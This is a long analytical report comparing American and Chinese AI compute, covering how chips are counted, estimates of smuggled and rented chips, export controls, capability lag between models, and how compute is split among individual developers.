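# Compute share versus model quality as the basis of a durable AI lead

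## Compute, model quality and what a lasting lead means

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable AI models, and people usually compare the two countries by the quality of their best models or by how much *compute* they have. Compute is the computing power of the specialised chips that companies use to train AI models, run them and test research ideas. The two comparisons give very different results. In *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang wrote that the leading American laboratories were six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts and that the United States had roughly seven times China's compute.

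The United States has a sevenfold advantage in compute, but its models lead by well under a year. That lead seems oddly small if compute matters as much as most people in the industry think. Some analysts answer that the compute gap is the real lead, and that model rankings at any given moment are a poor guide to who is ahead. On this view, the United States could lose first place on benchmarks for a few months without losing much that matters. Whether they are right depends on what one wants a lead for and how long each kind of lead lasts.

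### What AI chips do

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. To produce an answer, a computer combines the weights with the user's input through an enormous number of multiplications and additions. AI chips do many of these operations at once. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand for them exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), a primer by a research group that measures the inputs to AI. Using chip time for one job therefore leaves less for others.

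Companies use compute for three things: training, experiments and inference. *Training* produces the model by processing huge amounts of data and adjusting the weights little by little until the model performs well. *Experiments* are trial runs that researchers use to decide which ideas to include in the final training run. *Inference* is running a finished model to answer users or do work.

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the American frontier, in January 2025, many people mistook the cost of the final training run for the cost of the whole enterprise. DeepSeek had put the training cost of R1's underlying model at about $6 million. Gregory Allen, in written testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, objected that this figure left out the hundreds of experiments behind the run, later fine-tuning and all inference. Dario Amodei, the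 chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, made a similar point in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, citing press reports that DeepSeek had some 50,000 Nvidia chips, which he priced at about $1 billion. The two sums are not strictly comparable, since the first is for chip time and the second is for the chips themselves, and Amodei could not confirm the reports. But if the reports are anywhere near right, the final run used a small part of the capacity of DeepSeek's hardware.

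### How to count compute

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip. Total FLOP measures the size of a job, such as a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip.

AI chips differ widely in speed, so simply counting them is misleading. Analysts instead convert a mixed stock into *H100-equivalents*, named after Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from the early 2020s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak number of operations per second on 8-bit (low-precision) numbers by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. The ratio for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Some newer figures use the same method with Nvidia's faster B300 as the unit.

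H100-equivalents measure only rated speed, so two equal totals can differ in how much useful work their owners can get from them. A chip's usefulness also depends on how fast it can fetch data from memory and exchange data with neighbouring chips. Amodei described the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold in China, as less efficient for training and *more* efficient for producing answers, but the conversion gives it one number for both jobs. The number of chips needed also matters. Matching a cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, and the larger cluster would use more energy and be harder to coordinate, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary by the policy researcher Lennart Heim.

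A country's *aggregate compute* is everything its companies and government own or can use, and its *compute share* is that total as a percentage of the world's. The compute a company owns can differ greatly from the compute it can use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use; they rent it from cloud companies. Chinese companies also rent chips, some of them abroad, and some companies have obtained smuggled chips. The Chinese totals in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leave out both the chips rented abroad and the smuggled ones. *Compute access* is the compute an actor can actually run, regardless of who owns the chips or where they are.

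Epoch AI has published two compatible growth rates for compute, one for the total stock and one for additions to it. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In October 2026, Epoch AI measured the chips sold each quarter and found that their combined computing power has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

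When the world's stock of AI compute grows quickly, countries' shares of new chips show where the compute gap is heading, because old chips soon make up little of the total. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the stock tripled in 2025. Suppose a country starts such a year with 10% of the stock and takes 20% of the additions. The additions are twice the opening stock, so the country ends the year with (0.1 + 2 × 0.2) ÷ 3, or about 17% of the total. That is two-thirds of the way from 10% to 20%. A country that added nothing would end the year with a third of its original share.

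### Model quality and capability lag

*Model quality* means how capable a single model is, as shown by benchmarks and actual use. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and it becomes less informative as models improve. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* addresses this by comparing models era by era, with the best result of each era set to 100. On this scale, DeepSeek's V3 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring 94.1 against 95.5. But OpenAI had already released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A follower can therefore catch up on one era's tests just after the leader has moved on to the next era.

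*Capability lag* measures the difference in model quality as the number of months between one country's model reaching a level and the other country's best model matching it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, shows how to calculate the lag for models whose weights anyone can download. He counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, the lag was 64 days at release on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed without a better open model.

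Other measurements give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see and so cannot train towards, even by accident. Since January 2026 the best open models have trailed by an average of four months on a combined index from Epoch AI. That is a gap of 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These figures compare open models with closed ones, which only roughly corresponds to comparing China with America, because some American companies publish their best models and Chinese laboratories have begun to keep theirs to themselves, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026). Ostrovsky (2026), in *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*, cites an Epoch AI average of seven months for the lag between the two countries. Outsiders cannot measure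 models that laboratories have built but not released. It is safe to say that the lag is a matter of months, but any more exact figure depends on the test.

### When a lead lasts

A lead is durable to the extent that rivals cannot copy the advantage behind it, buy it or build their own, and that the advantage grows as its holder uses it.

Model weights are vulnerable to copying because they are a file, and anyone who steals the file has the model. A developer can also use *distillation*, which requires no theft of the file, to train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American model lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by such means. A rival can also build an equivalent model, and the lag is an estimate of how long that takes. A good model earns its owner money and speeds up work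 on its successor, but a rival with a copy gets some of the same benefits. Anthropic complains that Chinese laboratories already use American models in their own research.

Computing capacity, unlike a model, cannot be copied. Many people can share a chip, but only by dividing its time, so the operations one user runs are unavailable to everyone else. Someone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it. A rival therefore has to buy or build capacity, and it is much less clear whether it can get enough to catch up. China can buy foreign chips when the law allows it or when smugglers succeed, rent them abroad, or make its own. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the constraint on Chinese laboratories to scarce capital as well as to American policy.

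The US government began to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China in 2019 and of AI chips in October 2022. Allen explains that the 2022 *export controls* set thresholds for a chip's total processing power and for the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 degraded to stay under those thresholds, and the government banned sales of that chip to China too in October 2023. Later controls also covered high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. In January 2026 the Trump administration loosened the controls. The new rules could let Chinese companies buy 890,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to an estimate that Ostrovsky quotes, although Chinese customs officers at first turned the chips away.

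The plainest statement on the third test, growth through use, comes from *Global Compute and National Security*, published in July 2025 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It says the country with the strongest compute can train the most advanced systems, improve and deploy them at scale, and run the experiments that lead to better methods. It says these advantages "are likely to generate a self-reinforcing cycle of AI development", which other countries would find increasingly hard to break into. Better methods make each chip do more, and more capable systems help to produce the next ones.

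This cycle looks weak where it relies on algorithmic discoveries. CNAS reports that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given level of capability every eight months, and that such know-how is hard to contain, whereas chips are physical goods from a narrow supply chain. If American experiments produced a method that doubled what a chip can achieve, a sevenfold American advantage would double while the method stayed secret, but return to sevenfold once Chinese developers used it too. The cycle therefore widens the gap only if the leader keeps its discoveries secret for a while or converts them into something the follower cannot obtain, such as more chips. CNAS also makes its forecast conditional on current technical trends and warns that the American lead may prove short-lived.

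### Four claims in one

The statement "Compute matters more than having the best model" combines several claims, and the evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

- *Compute decides who trains the best models.* The short Chinese lag counts against this, at least in its simple form. A country with much less compute may still have enough for one excellent model.
- *Compute decides who can run the most AI.* If both sides' models need similar amounts of computation, this is close to arithmetic. What remains open is how much economic or military good the extra AI does.
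- *Compute decides who does AI research fastest.* Here everything turns on how far progress waits for chips, as opposed to ideas, and on what happens once AI systems supply many of the ideas.
- *Compute decides who keeps the lead.* For this the gap has to survive Chinese chipmaking, smuggling, rental and changes of policy in Washington.

People who stress compute make different claims about it. Heim expected Chinese models to catch up with American ones during 2025, and thought the American advantage lay in total capacity, especially the capacity to deploy AI across the economy. Amodei thinks that keeping millions of chips out of China would give the United States and its allies a temporary lead that AI-assisted research might make durable, though he also says that democracies must have the better models. Anthropic, which has a stake because it competes with the Chinese laboratories, expects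 a compute advantage to compound into better algorithms and then a lasting lead, but it ranks model intelligence as the most important front of the competition. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says "it all comes down to compute", but its *Why America Wins* adds that the compute must be concentrated in a single project to count, and forecasts a Chinese lag of only three to six months through 2028. CNAS expects the capability gap to widen if present trends hold and export controls constrain China more.

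Others doubt that either compute share or model quality is the right measure. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a Chinese bet that cheap, good-enough models, widely adopted and built into physical industry, will matter more than the frontier. Those who stress efficiency can point to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which puts the strongest open model only three points behind the top closed one, at three-fifths of the price. If nearly as good an answer takes much less computation, a smaller stock of chips can do more than its size suggests. But list price is only a rough guide to computation, because it also reflects profit margins and how badly the seller wants customers.

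## How much AI compute the United States and China have

Public data on AI compute are incomplete, and the companies that buy most of the chips rarely disclose how many they own. Researchers estimate national totals from chipmakers' accounts, customs records, lists of known data centres and, for smuggled chips, indictments and newspaper investigations. Their estimates of US compute range from about two to more than thirteen times China's. Most of that range exists because researchers count different things, and the estimates are much closer when they use the same definitions.

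### The main estimates

The oldest figures still cited come from a database of large AI clusters (groups of chips connected to work on one job) that Epoch AI helped compile. In spring 2025, American clusters had about 75% of the computing power in the database and Chinese clusters about 15%, but the database covered only 10 to 20% of the world's AI compute. A Federal Reserve note (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2025, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and information about China's computing infrastructure is scarce.

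Low coverage would not distort the ratio between the two countries if the database missed the same share of each country's compute. But if it held 15% of American compute and only 10% of Chinese compute, the true totals would be 75 ÷ 0.15 = 500 and 15 ÷ 0.10 = 150, a ratio of 3.3 to 1 rather than the recorded 5 to 1. With the two coverage rates swapped, the ratio would be 7.5 to 1. The database alone cannot show which ratio is closer to the truth.

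A chart in Heim's RAND commentary, from the same spring, puts the United States' share of the world's compute at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of 6.4 to 1. Yet Heim writes that the United States has "roughly 10 times more compute capacity than China", which would put China's share below 8% if the American share were 77%. The difference matters for his argument because he reasons that the number of AI workers a country can deploy rises in proportion to its compute. He does not reconcile the two figures, and the chart is safer to quote because it at least states both shares.

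Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies *owned* just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%. That is a ratio of about 13 to 1, and it leaves out smaller American owners such as xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Epoch AI estimates how many chips have been sold worldwide from earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage. It then divides the chips among buyers. For China, it adds up Nvidia's reported revenue from the chips it designed for the Chinese market, includes earlier legal sales, and assigns every Huawei AI chip to Chinese customers.

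Epoch AI then counted compute by *location* in October 2026, using customs records and estimates of domestic production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself, a ratio of about 7 to 1.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a newsletter article from early 2026, puts the compute that Chinese companies can *use* at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world's total or slightly more. In December 2026, the researchers Konstantin Pilz and Saif Khan published *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, which projects an American compute lead at the end of 2026 of about 11 to 1 if chips are counted by the country they are in, and 8.1 to 1 if they are counted by the home country of whoever uses them.

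Chinese sources describe a much smaller US lead. Li (2026) reported in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* on a speech that Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering gave at an industry conference that September. Wu put the US share of global computing capacity at 46% and China's at 21%, a ratio of just over 2 to 1.

| Estimate | Date of the figures | Method | What it counts | US | China | Ratio | Coverage and gaps |
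|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's cluster data | Spring 2025 | List of individual clusters | AI clusters, by location | 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 | 10 to 20% of the world's AI compute; Chinese figures are a lower bound |
| Heim, for RAND | Spring 2025 | Chart of national totals | Compute for research, training, deployment and other uses | 77% | 12% | 6.4 to 1 | Text says roughly 10 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, chip owners | End of 2025 | Chip sales divided among buyers | Chips bought through official channels, by owner | 71% (five companies) | Just over 5% | About 13 to 1 | Leaves out smuggled and rented chips, smaller American owners and most Chinese chip designers |
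| ChinaTalk | Early 2026 | Sum of every channel of supply | Chips that Chinese companies can use | No estimate | About 14% | None | Very uncertain for smuggled and rented chips |
| Epoch AI, chip imports | 2022 to 2026 | Customs and production data | AI chips, by location | 72% | About 10% | 7 to 1 | Leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad |
| Wu, reported by Li | September 2026 | Conference speech | "Global computing capacity" | 46% | 21% | 2.2 to 1 | Not limited to AI chips |
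| Pilz and Khan | End of 2026 | Projection | AI compute, by location | No share | No share | 11 to 1 | Assigns rented chips to the host country |
| Pilz and Khan | End of 2026 | Projection | AI compute, by the user's home country | No share | No share | 8.1 to 1 | Includes chips that Chinese companies use abroad |

The round numbers in policy essays fall within the range of these counts. Wang's essay in Freedom Frequency gives a ratio of seven to one, and Parrack bases an argument on nine to one. Each ratio is defensible under a different definition.

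### From chips owned to chips used

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reportedly uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation after the H100) through a Malaysian cloud provider, according to Zuhair's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*. Those chips count toward China's total only if compute is counted by who uses it, rather than by who owns it or where it is located.

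The American total has the same problem. American cloud companies commonly build data centres abroad, and Epoch AI credits each chip to the cloud company that owns it, whoever rents it. So the 71% includes chips outside the United States and chips rented by foreign customers, some of them Chinese.

The ChinaTalk article breaks the Chinese total into parts. The table adds them up in stages and compares the running total with 20 million H100-equivalents, the figure for the world's stock that ChinaTalk takes from Epoch AI.

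| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Running total | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 0.46 million | 2% |
| Huawei chips | 700,000 | See next row | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Chips from other Chinese designers | 200,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million, with Huawei | 1.37 million | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 1.82 million | 9% |
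| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 2.84 million | 14% |

Epoch AI's ownership estimate corresponds to the top two rows, which total about 6% here and just over 5% in its own calculation. It includes Huawei's chips but not those of smaller Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and the chip units of Alibaba and Baidu, which add about one percentage point. Adding smuggled chips raises China's share to about 9%, close to the 10% that Epoch AI found when it counted chips by location, and adding rented chips raises it to 14%. Much of the apparent conflict between 5%, 10% and 14% is therefore due to which of these chips each researcher counted. The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because ChinaTalk took many of its sales figures from Epoch AI.

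Chinese companies' legal purchases changed closely with the export rules. Before October 2022 they could buy Nvidia's A100, and they bought perhaps 198,000. Over the following year they bought about 116,000 H800s and 121,000 A800s, a similarly degraded version of the A100. They then bought about 1.5 million H20s before Washington stopped sales in April 2025. Legal purchases are the most certain part of the total because the sellers are listed companies that report their revenue.

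Huawei's part depends heavily on a single enforcement failure, in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million chip dies (the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits) for Huawei through a proxy company, in breach of the controls. RAND put their computing power as equivalent to about 1 million H100s, more than the combined power of all the Huawei chips that ChinaTalk counted a year later. The two figures are compatible because a die in storage is not yet a finished chip in a customer's server.

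ChinaTalk also published a separate estimate based on the compute Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, and it came to nearly the same 2.8 million. The two authors worked independently and compared results only at the end, which is some reassurance. But ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude, and both methods have such wide ranges that the close match between their midpoints may be partly luck.

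### How many chips smugglers brought in

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) contains the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling into China. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers estimated the traffic at both ends, as chips left legitimate supply chains and as they reached Chinese buyers.

On the supply side, the researchers added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for most of that total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting hardware worth $2.5 billion, and reporters found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. The researchers lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some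 of the chips may never have reached China. They then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, assuming that the authorities and the press had found about a quarter of all smuggled chips. This gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The buyer-side estimate multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each one handles. The assumed number of sellers for 2024 is between 38 and 150. The volume per seller is much less certain, ranging from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The estimate also includes an allowance for companies that arrange their own smuggling. The median is 700,000 chips.

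The final figure combines the two estimates, with more weight on the one for diverted chips because the court cases give specific quantities. Both estimates are uncertain. The share of smuggling that is detected could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, and the researchers based their central guess partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. A single new case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000 after the Supermicro news.

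Other estimates of smuggling are lower than Epoch AI's, but the ranges overlap. CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and that they provided between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired that year, with a median of 10%. Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each of which counts as about 2.5 H100s.

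Trade statistics provide evidence of smuggling that does not rely on journalists or prosecutors. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion gap, because smugglers have to hide shipments from the exporting country but have much less reason to hide them from China, where selling the chips is legal. At the price in the Supermicro case, where $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100-equivalents, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000. This does not add to the 660,000, since some of these chips may also be in the court cases, but it supports the view that smuggling runs to hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents.

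At the median estimate of 660,000, smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's stock of AI compute. Nvidia sold these chips, so the world total already includes them under other owners. Counting them as China's therefore hardly changes the total, but it raises China's share from just over 5% to a little over 8%. The share would be under 7% at the low end of the range and nearly 13% at the high end. The five American companies' 71% is about 13 times China's share without the smuggled chips, between 8 and 9 times at the median, and less than 6 times at the high end. Smuggling thus supplies around a third of all the compute in China, but still leaves the United States far ahead.

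### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Renting compute is the largest item in ChinaTalk's list and the hardest to measure. Epoch AI describes it as generally permitted under current American rules, subject to sanctions screening and limits on how customers use the chips. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, the rules do not cap how much compute a Chinese customer can rent remotely, even on Nvidia's newest chips, and cloud providers do not publish how much they rent out this way.

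ChinaTalk built its estimate from individual projects: clusters that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba use in Southeast Asia, smaller facilities with known chip counts, and data centres in America, Europe and elsewhere in Asia that appear in tender documents. It then multiplied the total by an uncertain factor to allow for undiscovered projects. The largest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates for ByteDance. All four big American cloud companies declined to tell ChinaTalk what share of their compute serves Chinese firms.

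The delay in sending data over long distances seems unlikely to stop Chinese companies from using these chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk thinks it might. A training run needs fast connections among the chips inside the data centre, but it matters little if the engineers' commands take a fraction of a second longer to arrive. A more likely obstacle, which a reader of the article suggested, is that Chinese rules restrict the export of user data that a company might want to train on.

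Pilz and Khan's two ratios show how renting changes the national balance. They project that Chinese companies will be using about 670,000 B300-equivalents abroad at the end of 2026. A B300 has roughly the same rated 8-bit speed as a B200, or about 2.5 H100s, so this is about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is near the top of ChinaTalk's range for early 2026, which is plausible because the projection is for later in the year.

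Counting the compute that Chinese companies use abroad as China's can lower the ratio of American to Chinese compute from 11 to 8.1. Suppose that data centres in China hold 1.87 million B300-equivalents and data centres in the United States hold 11 times as many, or 20.6 million. Adding the 670,000 that Chinese companies use abroad raises China's total by more than a third, to 2.54 million. If the American total stays the same, the ratio is 20.6 ÷ 2.54, or 8.1.

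The starting totals in this example were chosen to fit the study's two ratios, and the real national totals could differ from them a good deal. The example also assumes that all the rented chips are in third countries. If they were in the United States instead, they would also have to be subtracted from the American total, and the ratio would be 19.9 ÷ 2.54, or 7.8 to 1, so their location makes little difference. A larger simplification is that the example ignores American companies' own use of data centres abroad. Counting that use would push the ratio back up.

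The count by user better measures what Chinese companies can train and run today, but it includes rented chips abroad, which a foreign government can cut off. The count by location is therefore a better measure of what China could rely on in a conflict, because a foreign government cannot easily cut off chips in places like Inner Mongolia.

### AI chips or all computing

Wu's figures are hard to reconcile with any of these counts. If China had 21% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, it would have had more than 4 million H100-equivalents, which is close to the top of ChinaTalk's range even when that range includes every rented chip. Wu's 46% for the United States is far below the share that five American companies alone own.

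Wu was probably speaking of computing in general. Ordinary servers that run websites, payments and databases are part of a country's computing capacity, and China has a great many of them, but they contribute almost nothing to training or running large AI models. Li reports separate statistics from the same conference for "intelligent computing", the Chinese term for AI compute, which grew 177%, or nearly 2.8-fold, in the year to June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, computing capacity measured at 8-bit precision grew 2.6-fold in a recent year. By its own official numbers, China has therefore roughly kept pace with the world, so its share of AI compute has stayed about the same.

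A speech on a Chinese government website, cited by a reader of the ChinaTalk article, puts the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025 (a petaFLOP is a million billion operations). An H100 performs about one petaFLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, so if the official figure uses that precision, it amounts to about 1.6 million H100s, compared with ChinaTalk's count of 1.8 million for chips physically in China. If it uses 8-bit precision, it amounts to only half as many H100s. In either case, the official figure is not evidence that Western researchers have missed most of China's AI chips. The 21% and 5% figures differ mainly because they are shares of different things.

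### Rated speed and useful work

Nearly all these totals are based on chips' rated speed, which is a poor guide to inference performance. A chip producing an answer has to fetch the model's weights from memory repeatedly, and it often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. *Memory bandwidth*, the speed at which the chip can read its memory, may therefore matter more than arithmetic speed.

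A ratio based on rated speed can understate China's capacity for inference, and the H20 is the clearest example. It has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H200 but very high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running models. Yet China's 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. If each counted as one H100, the chips in China would total about 3.1 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.8 million. Adjusting only the H20 would raise China's share too much, however, because many newer American chips also have more memory bandwidth than the H100 and would need a similar adjustment.

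Epoch AI has begun to publish an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI reports that, by this measure, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while rated compute grew 2.6-fold. Because the two measures give such different growth rates, they could also give different national shares.

Other corrections would lower estimates of China's usable compute. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the country's main source of new AI compute by rated speed, but Epoch AI cautions that the same may not be true of performance. Independent tests of Huawei's hardware are scarce. Smuggled Nvidia chips come without the manufacturer's support, which makes it harder to keep a large cluster running. Some chips in the totals have also burned out by now, and ChinaTalk does not subtract them.

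Epoch AI counts most chips when the designer books the revenue, which can be weeks or months before a data centre switches them on. This delay normally has little effect on a national share, but it had a large one in late 2026. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so the stockpile equals about 600,000 H100s, or about a third of all the compute that ChinaTalk found in China in early 2026. China's total includes these chips only if one counts purchases rather than working machines.

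### The trend through 2025

The published figures for China's share of AI compute do not show a trend, because each was produced by a different method. The 15% figure for spring 2025 comes from a partial list of clusters, the 5% figure for the end of 2025 from an estimate of ownership, and the 10% figure for October 2026 from a count by location.

Epoch AI's ownership data meet that condition. They show that the Chinese share fell through the end of 2025, while the five American companies' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71%. The Chinese share fell because the world's stock tripled in 2025 and Chinese companies lost their legal supply of Nvidia chips partway through the year. Washington banned H20 sales to China in April and lifted the ban in July, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip.

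This decline counts only chips that Chinese companies bought through official channels, and smuggling was growing. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, which raised smuggled chips from about 2% of the world's stock to about 3%. The official Chinese share probably fell by more than a percentage point in 2025. If so, the share of compute physically in China also fell, but by less than in the ownership data.

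The trend in compute access is unknown. Nobody has published year-by-year figures for rented chips, and the big clusters in Southeast Asia are recent. Renting may have made up for much or all of what Chinese companies lost in direct purchases.

The size of China's compute stock is also uncertain. ChinaTalk's 90% range is 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9 to 24% of the world's stock. If American companies and other American users had about 70%, they led China in usable compute by about 5 to 1 in early 2026, though the ratio could have been as low as 3 to 1 or as high as 8 to 1. Pilz and Khan's projection of 8.1 to 1 for the end of 2026 is at the top of that range. Their ratio may be higher than 5 to 1 because the gap widens during the year, or because they count fewer Chinese chips than ChinaTalk does.

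## National totals and the compute of single companies

A country's compute share includes the chips of many companies, but a single company trains each model on the chips it owns or rents. The country's other chips are used to recommend videos, serve cloud customers and train other companies' models. A lead of 8 or 11 to 1 between the two countries therefore does not show how much more compute the best-equipped American developer has than the best-equipped Chinese one. A country with a fifth of its rival's compute could have the larger project if it put most of its chips into one effort and its rival spread its chips over a dozen companies.

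### The pooling calculation

The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and it expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027. Individual companies had much smaller shares than their countries. Google had about 15% of the world's compute, OpenAI 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%.

In the group's scenario, China has 15% of the world's compute. It starts to merge this compute in 2026 and puts 10% of the world's total into one national project. American compute stays divided among companies, though the leading company's share grows to between 15 and 20% of the world's total. The US as a whole still has five times as much compute as China (75% against 15%), but the leading American project has only 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese one. The group uses this smaller gap to explain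 why China trails by just three to six months.

Besides stable shares and the growth of the American leader, the forecast assumes that the US government keeps enforcing its chip controls poorly, that China pools "almost all" of its compute while the United States barely pools any, and that China nearly finishes pooling by 2027. The group calls these assumptions conservative because dropping any of them would widen the American lead. But 10% is only two-thirds of China's 15%. If China pooled all of it, it would match an American leader with 15%, so the calculation is not quite a worst case for the United States.

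The assumption about China's share has held only if chips rented abroad count as China's, as they do in ChinaTalk's 14%. It was a good guess that enforcement would be poor in 2025, but American policy changed in November 2026, when the Commerce Department introduced a new rule, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a joint effort by the US government and American laboratories against chip smuggling, chip rental outside China and distillation. It is too early to know how much of this will work.

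### How much compute the American developers use

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute from the electrical capacity the company disclosed, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. That much power can run about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million worldwide, of which 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI therefore used roughly 10 to 15% of the compute in operation. The five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half.

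In September 2026 Epoch AI published separate estimates for all five. The last column of the table shows each median divided by the 16 million chips.

| Developer, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range | Share of working compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
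| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

The compute a company owns can also differ from the compute it uses to develop frontier models. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but roughly half of that goes to its cloud business, and Google uses some of the rest to select advertisements and videos. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind, the part of Google that builds its frontier models, used slightly under half of Google's total. Some developers also rent compute from competitors. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) describes a Memphis data centre whose 276,000 H100-equivalents belong to SpaceXAI, though Anthropic has contracted to use all of them. That contract, signed in May 2026, covers compute equal to nearly a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Rentals can evidently concentrate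 American compute without any government plan.

In May, Epoch AI expected the leading companies' share of the world's compute to keep growing. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, while the world's total tripled. If the two leading companies held 20% of the world's compute and their share kept growing by a third each year, it would reach 40% within two and a half years.

Newer figures make the trend less clear. In their December 2026 study, Pilz and Khan estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic each have about 1.8 million B300-equivalents, or some 4.5 million H100-equivalents. For OpenAI, that is about 2.6 times the estimate for the end of 2025. World capacity has recently grown at about the same pace, so OpenAI's share probably stayed near 10 to 15% instead of reaching the 15 to 20% in the AI Futures forecast. Anthropic's compute grew nearly fourfold, catching up with OpenAI's. These growth rates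 are rough because they compare estimates from two groups that used different methods.

### Which companies to compare

Pilz and Khan also estimate that the top five Chinese developers have an average of 130,000 B300-equivalents, compared with 1.37 million for the top five American developers. The ratio is 10.5 to 1 in favor of the American developers, with an 80% interval from 6 to 1 up to 18 to 1. Seed, ByteDance's AI research team, has about 350,000 and DeepSeek has about 35,000, so the ratio between an American and a Chinese developer depends heavily on which two are compared.

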